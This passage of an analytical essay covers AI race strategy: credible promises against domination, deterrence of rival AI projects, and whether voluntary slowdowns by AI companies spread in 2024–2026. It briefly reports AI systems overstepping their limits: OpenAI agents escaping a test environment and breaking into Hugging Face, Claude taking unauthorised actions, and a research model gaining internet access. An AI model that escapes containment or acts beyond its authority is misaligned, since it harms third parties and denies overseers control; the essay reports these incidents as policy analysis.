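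Kydd's peaceful states could prove themselves by making a sacrifice that a greedy state would refuse to make. Patell and Guest show why this fails when domination is at stake. Suppose an aggressive United States values domination at 100, a peaceful one values it at zero, and either would lose 30 in a preventive war. If a sacrifice of 10 would prevent the war, both types would make it. If preventing the war took a sacrifice of 50, the peaceful type would rather face the war, while the aggressive type would still make the sacrifice and come out 50 ahead. A large sacrifice would therefore be evidence of bad intentions.

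A penalty that applies only if the United States tramples someone works better. If the penalty is above 100, even the aggressive type gains by keeping its word, so rivals don't need to know which type they face. But it is hard to find a penalty that is large enough and that a dominant country couldn't escape. Patell and Guest consider ordinary policies and some that would need new technology.

| Mechanism | What would make it believable | Main weakness |
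|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy and public promises | Officials repeat them for years and would lose face by breaking them | A dominant country may stop caring about its reputation |
| Written rules that tell AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty | The systems would refuse to help with an attack | Developers can't guarantee refusals, and rivals can't easily check |
| Chips that block threatening capabilities | The limit is built into the hardware | The technology may take years, and permitted research could still produce weapons |
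| Cautious appointments, and more oversight by Congress | A president would find it harder to attack alone | Officials and laws change |
| Assets held abroad, or "escrow" | The holder could destroy them if the United States attacked | They may be worth too little, or the United States may seize them back |
| "Active shields", weapons that fire only in response to aggression | They would be useless for a first strike | Either side might fool the sensors, and other weapons may lack the limits |
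| Automatic disabling of American assets after an American first strike | Nobody has to decide to impose the penalty | A false alarm could trigger it, and new systems may lack it |

Some of these would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill would have required presidents to consult Congress before a significant armed conflict, but it covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack with AI-designed weapons might take less time and involve no soldiers. Covert operations are also a likely way for a country to use a decisive advantage, and American law lets presidents delay telling the full intelligence committees about them.

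Escrow works badly if the United States gets its assets back on a fixed date, because an aggressive government could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest suggest keeping American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could use them remotely for as long as they liked, but the host country could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack. Patell and Guest admit that this and the other speculative measures are far from anything the United States would accept today.

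In the hardest case, rivals are confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it against them. Patell and Guest think a credible promise might still be possible then, but only with many policies working together and some technical breakthroughs. For instance, a guarantee that AI systems would refuse to help with an attack would have to cover every secret system and any later system that earlier ones helped build. Making such a guarantee permanent would be dangerous, because developers might be unable to correct a system with the wrong goals.

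Rivals are probably less certain than that, which makes the task easier. In the earlier example, the government put the chance of subjugation at 21 per cent and would attack above 20. It would not attack if it put the chance that the United States would use its advantage at 47 per cent instead of 50. If the government were sure that AI would give the United States a decisive advantage, that estimate would have to fall below 20 per cent. Rivals may also expect to catch up eventually, so the promise may not have to last forever.

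Hendrycks and Khoja are more pessimistic. They say that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises of peaceful intent. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything that would constrain the United States once it had the advantage, but adds that subjugating China might still not be worth it.

Even if rivals completely believed a government's promise not to attack anyone with its AI, the government couldn't promise to keep control of a system that it doesn't know how to control. Rivals who fear a misaligned system would still have a reason to stop the project.

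### Threats that need promises

Patell and Guest cite Thomas Schelling's point that deterrence needs restraint toward an adversary who cooperates as well as a threat against one who doesn't. Telling a country to stop or face attack gives it little reason to stop if it expects an attack anyway.

Suppose racing is worth 40 to a country before counting the risk of attack, and an attack would subtract 100. If racing carries an 80 per cent chance of attack, it is worth −40 on average. If holding back carries a 10 per cent chance, it is worth −10, so the country holds back. If poor intelligence raises that chance to 60 per cent, holding back is worth −60 and the country should race, even though the threat against racing is as strong as before. False alarms therefore weaken deterrence as well as risking an accidental war.

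Under MAIM, a country that holds back needs to believe that its rival will leave it alone and won't use the pause to get ahead. Delaney thinks that if China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own, the United States would probably escalate. If China offered to limit its own development, the United States would be more likely to comply. In 2018 the United States left its nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. That record makes it harder for Washington to convince a rival that compliance will be rewarded.

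Threats and promises can also work against each other. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, notes that a country can't both fully protect its AI projects to discourage an attack and leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Preparing to punish an attacker can create a security dilemma. Patell and Guest acknowledge that public limits on AI weapons may alarm rivals by suggesting that the United States is close to having such weapons.

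Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would also have the United States protect and disperse its data centres, keep up with China, and prepare society for attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise favour resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. These measures are less provocative than threats of sabotage, but they would make it harder for China to stop an American project that it feared. Mazarr worries less about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without allowing one country to dominate suddenly. If progress is faster, efforts to protect data centres could frighten a rival into attacking before the protection is complete.

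Some measures help with both threats and promises. If a country can tell who sabotaged its data centre, it can threaten the culprit and is less likely to retaliate against an innocent party. Backups for essential services reduce the damage from an attack without threatening anyone. Better ways to verify what AI projects are doing would make it easier to catch a country that is racing and to leave a compliant one alone.

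Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AI could do for its armed forces when its rival is already nervous. The American government has limited influence over such claims, because AI companies have reason to make large ones when looking for investors.

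## When one AI company holds back, do others follow?

Since 2018, leading AI companies have turned down contracts and delayed models, usually in public, so there is some evidence of how their rivals react.

### Refusing military work

In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract, which was modest but could have led to larger ones. That June it also promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The pledge did not depend on what other companies did, and it allowed Google to do other work for the armed forces.

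Google's rivals did not follow its example, and the Pentagon found other suppliers. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took on much of the Maven work. In 2024 OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies. Google moved in the same direction in February 2025, when it removed its weapons pledge after seven years. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

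One refusal seldom stops a buyer that has several suppliers. Suppose four companies could build a system and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. If one of them promises never to build it, the chance rises only to 51 per cent.

Anthropic set narrower limits than Google had. It sold its Claude models to the military but ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Fudan University notes that after a contract in July 2025, Claude became the first leading model authorised for the American government's classified networks. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits. Lee (2026) reported for Business Insider that current and former staff at Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google had signed a petition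 against mass surveillance and weapons that can kill without human oversight.

The Defense Department then cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, and that the deal left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If he was right, Anthropic's refusal may have helped establish those limits even though the company lost the work.

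Anthropic also won some customers. In the days after the dispute, Claude reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States. A company that sold mainly to governments could not have made up its losses by attracting consumers.

### Karp's case for building weapons

Alexander Karp, the head of Palantir, argues in *The Technological Republic* (2025), written with Nicholas Zamiska, that engineers should not refuse military work. American software companies grew out of government-funded research and still depend on the country's protection, so he thinks they owe it something in return. Yet many of their best engineers have worked on advertising and shopping. Karp also argues that adversaries will build AI weapons whatever American engineers decide, and that a country without them will be exposed if they become as important to deterrence as nuclear weapons were. He thinks elected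 governments, not software companies, should decide when to use them.

Frisch and Peierls reasoned similarly in 1940, and anyone who thinks they were right should take Karp seriously. But while the expectation that adversaries will build a weapon is a reason to have a counter to it, it doesn't justify every use a government might want. Refusing to help with mass surveillance of Americans does not weaken the United States against China, though refusing to help with autonomous weapons might, if enemy drones can react faster than a human operator. Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons was that current models are too unreliable, which could change.

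Karp's point about elected governments is a good reason for a company not to sabotage a lawful policy. But a company that declines a contract leaves the government free to hire someone else or change the law. Engineers also have the most influence before they hand over the product, as Rotblat's experience at Los Alamos suggests.

Palantir profits from the policy Karp recommends, and it gained work when Google withdrew. That is a reason to check his claims about adversaries, though it doesn't make them wrong.

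### Safety policies that bend to competition

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the precautions it would need as its models became more capable. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level. The promise had an exception for extreme emergencies but not for ordinary competition. One such emergency would be a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause a global catastrophe.

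Rivals soon published policies of their own. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework the following May.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

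The clause is unlikely to discourage carelessness, although it looks a little like tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat works because the other side dislikes the retaliation. A careless company may not mind if OpenAI becomes less careful too, and some of the extra risk would fall on everyone else.

Such clauses can also spread one company's low standards. Say three companies have safeguards that score 90, 80 and 50, and the two more careful ones decide to stay no more than 10 points above the least careful. Both drop to 60. (The scores are invented, and OpenAI's conditions would make a drop that large harder to justify.)

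Anthropic weakened its promise on 24 February 2026, in the third version of its policy. According to GovAI, the company's main reason was a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what every leading developer does, so a careful company that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. Under the new policy, Anthropic is still supposed to delay when it has a significant lead, but only until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk or until it has used up the lead.

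In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent", and that outsiders could now only choose whether to trust the company's leaders. Rivals who might have matched a firm promise now have less reason to make one, though one could argue in Anthropic's defence that a promise it would have broken under pressure was misleading anyway.

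The new condition also limits how long a delay can last. A company two months ahead can hold back for about two months, and a company in a close race can hardly hold back at all. Leading developers are usually close together, so the policy will rarely require much delay.

### A petition for help with slowing down

By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were asking governments to solve this problem. In June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a mechanism to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing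 the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not yet ask any company to do so. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Outside experts told Nolan that companies wanted neutral rules, with checks, that would apply to all of them at once.

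OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10 per cent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3 per cent) and 199 from Google (about 2 per cent). Mowshowitz thought the cautious wording was right because it let people sign without agreeing on how soon a slowdown might be necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that it played down the danger of extinction.

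Signing the petition was a small sacrifice, so it is weak evidence that the companies would accept real limits. It is better evidence that many people who knew the technology well feared losing control of it.

### Three steps and an accord

In September Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and said developers should slow down now. He had thought the idea made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he believed that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

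- Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. They would need government help, partly because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

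Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. This made its conduct easier to check but did not limit its speed.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Elon Musk and Altman both endorsed Amodei's essay, though in June a person quoted in Scientific American had said that Musk "would never slow down". But Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, told a conference that week to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

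President Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, along with OpenAI's president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of protection: controls on each model, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company can develop AI.

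Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the accord as an accomplishment, saying companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In less than three weeks, the companies had agreed in writing to a version of Amodei's first step. They had praised a slower pace but had not committed to one.

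### What the companies held back

Some companies did slow down on their own for short periods in 2026.

| Company and date | What it held back | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Model training, for a time | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, by 1 September | Some training and new product features | Claude had taken unauthorised actions; reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning |
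| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short in alignment tests |
| Anthropic, November to January | At least six weeks before pretraining its next leading model | Longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its safety progress |

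Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stresses that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping. OpenAI shelved one model but released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision did not keep the company out of the competition for long.

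None of these decisions to slow down depended on a rival doing the same, and most followed trouble with the company's own models. The companies slowed down at roughly the same time, which could mean they were following one another, but the break-in at Hugging Face may have frightened several of them at once. Bad news about a shared technology can therefore lead rivals to hold back without trusting one another, though the restraint may end when the alarm fades.

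Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the early pauses a good first step. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, and that companies still seemed to lack serious controls that they could build in the extra time.

### How much time did Anthropic's delay buy?

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced the six-week delay and outlined five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit to testing and auditing, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also face a speed limit on using AI to build its own successors. The government could block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Unlike Anthropic's voluntary steps, such a law would also apply to its American rivals.

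The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly better model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects it to matter much less. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic is delaying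 one training run but continuing its research, so it can start the run in January with better methods.

The waiting periods make a bigger difference if companies keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
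| 60-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 months or more | 126 days |

The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The other figures are Lifland's, and the second row uses his estimates for a wait of 60 to 90 days. Both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Each wait delays a developer by less than its full length because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But the delays add up as new models arrive.

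None of these measures comes close to the year or two that Amodei hoped for. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström compares the industry to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei is proposing to slow down to 85.

Besides delaying dangerous models, holding back can free staff to work on safety. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment. If 100 people spend the full six weeks on safety, they will do more than eleven person-years of work. The AI Futures estimate measures only how much later dangerous models arrive, not how much safer they might be.

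### Does good practice spread?

Amodei has long argued that a careful company can improve its rivals by competing with them. He calls this a "race to the top", by which he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said this. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

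Some evidence suggests that other companies do follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies after Anthropic did. In 2026 OpenAI gave vetted defenders special access to a powerful hacking model a month after Anthropic had done so, and the White House accord called for outside evaluators. But the companies may have had other reasons, and the account of what recruits achieve comes from Amodei himself. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead rivals about what attracts staff.

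The practices that spread also required companies to give up fairly little. A company can publish a policy or admit an auditor and still sell the same products. Giving up weapons work or promising to pause could make it lose contracts or fall behind competitors. Rivals did not adopt Google's ban on weapons work, and Anthropic loosened its own promise to pause. Competition for staff and customers seems able to spread a restraint only when a company gains more in reputation than it loses in business.

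Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. This speedup is Mowshowitz's main objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic encourages others to copy its safety practices but also to race towards superintelligence, which is a bad trade if, as he believes, even the best current practices are inadequate. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence its rivals from second place, so Anthropic could slow down somewhat without losing all its influence.

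### Restraint that helps the company

Many critics doubt that Anthropic is giving up much. Scientific American noted that the company called for a pause mechanism in June, days after confidentially filing for an initial public offering (IPO). The Executive Brief quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who called the proposal "cost-free" rhetoric and "perfectly timed for the IPO". The economist Luis Garicano suspected that leading companies wanted to frighten governments into banning open-weight models, which threaten their profits.

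Investors did not seem to consider the delay in November a serious sacrifice. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced it, eleven days after they began trading. One day's price is poor evidence, though, since other news may have moved it.

Kydd's reasoning implies that restraint reveals little about a company's intentions when the company profits from it, though such restraint may still do good. Amodei's race to the top depends on careful companies doing well, because otherwise their rivals would have no reason to copy them. It is more useful to ask whether a practice makes AI safer, which outside evaluators can help to answer without judging anyone's motives.

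Critics who say restraint is empty and critics who say it hands the lead to others cannot both be right about the same delay. If six weeks postpones Anthropic's next advances by only a few days, rivals gain very little, whereas a large gain for rivals would mean that Anthropic had made a real sacrifice. Anthropic could lose customers to a competitor even while the field as a whole hardly slows, which would make its restraint sincere but not very effective. The July petitioners were worried about this outcome.

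### Would stopping alone change the politics?

On 6 December Amodei wrote that the American AI industry should pause only as part of a global pause that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought a global slowdown was more realistic than a pause. In his scenario, democracies would impose their own controls and constrain China through security measures and export limits, while China would limit its own development because AI could threaten the Communist Party.

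Lifland and his colleagues instead want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. They think making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown in one country can't be enough.

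Some people make a similar argument about a single company. If Anthropic stopped improving its models for three months, moved all its staff to safety work and let outsiders verify this, leaders of other companies who have said they might stop if their rivals did would have to explain why they were carrying on. Politicians would also find it harder to dismiss warnings about the danger as advertising. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April, governments took notice, and the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute.

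A company's choice to stop may affect what others do, so the calculation differs from the stag hunt, where a player has to guess what the other will do anyway. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that stopping alone would leave the company 3 points worse off and a general slowdown would leave it 12 points better off. It should then stop if there is more than a 20 per cent chance that its example would bring about the slowdown. Ending the pause after three months if nobody followed would reduce the loss and lower the threshold.

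Sceptics think the chance is much lower. A company can surprise the world this way only once, and if it loses too much revenue, it may be unable to pay for the computing its safety research needs. A vague announcement might also look irrational or self-serving. Other developers would be more likely to stop if the company published evidence that its newest model was dangerous, outside evaluators confirmed it, and rivals found the same problem in their own models. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria persuaded others partly by publishing detailed reasons for their fear.

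The events of 2026 fit the sceptics' view better, though no leading company has tried a full pause. A frightening incident and a prominent appeal led every major developer to endorse a slower pace, but the government responded with a voluntary accord that did not require one. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports that a panel gave a 19 per cent chance that deliberate pacing, voluntary or compulsory, will delay by a year or more the arrival of AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. That chance is low, but high enough to give some reason to prepare for a slowdown.

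On 8 December, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded to Amodei by calling for "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework based on broad consensus to keep AI "safe, reliable and under control". In the remarks quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026), she neither accepted nor rejected a pause. The same article says that Trump has rejected calls for a pause because it would give China an edge. Amodei has no authority to offer China an American pause, so Mao had no definite proposal to accept or refuse.
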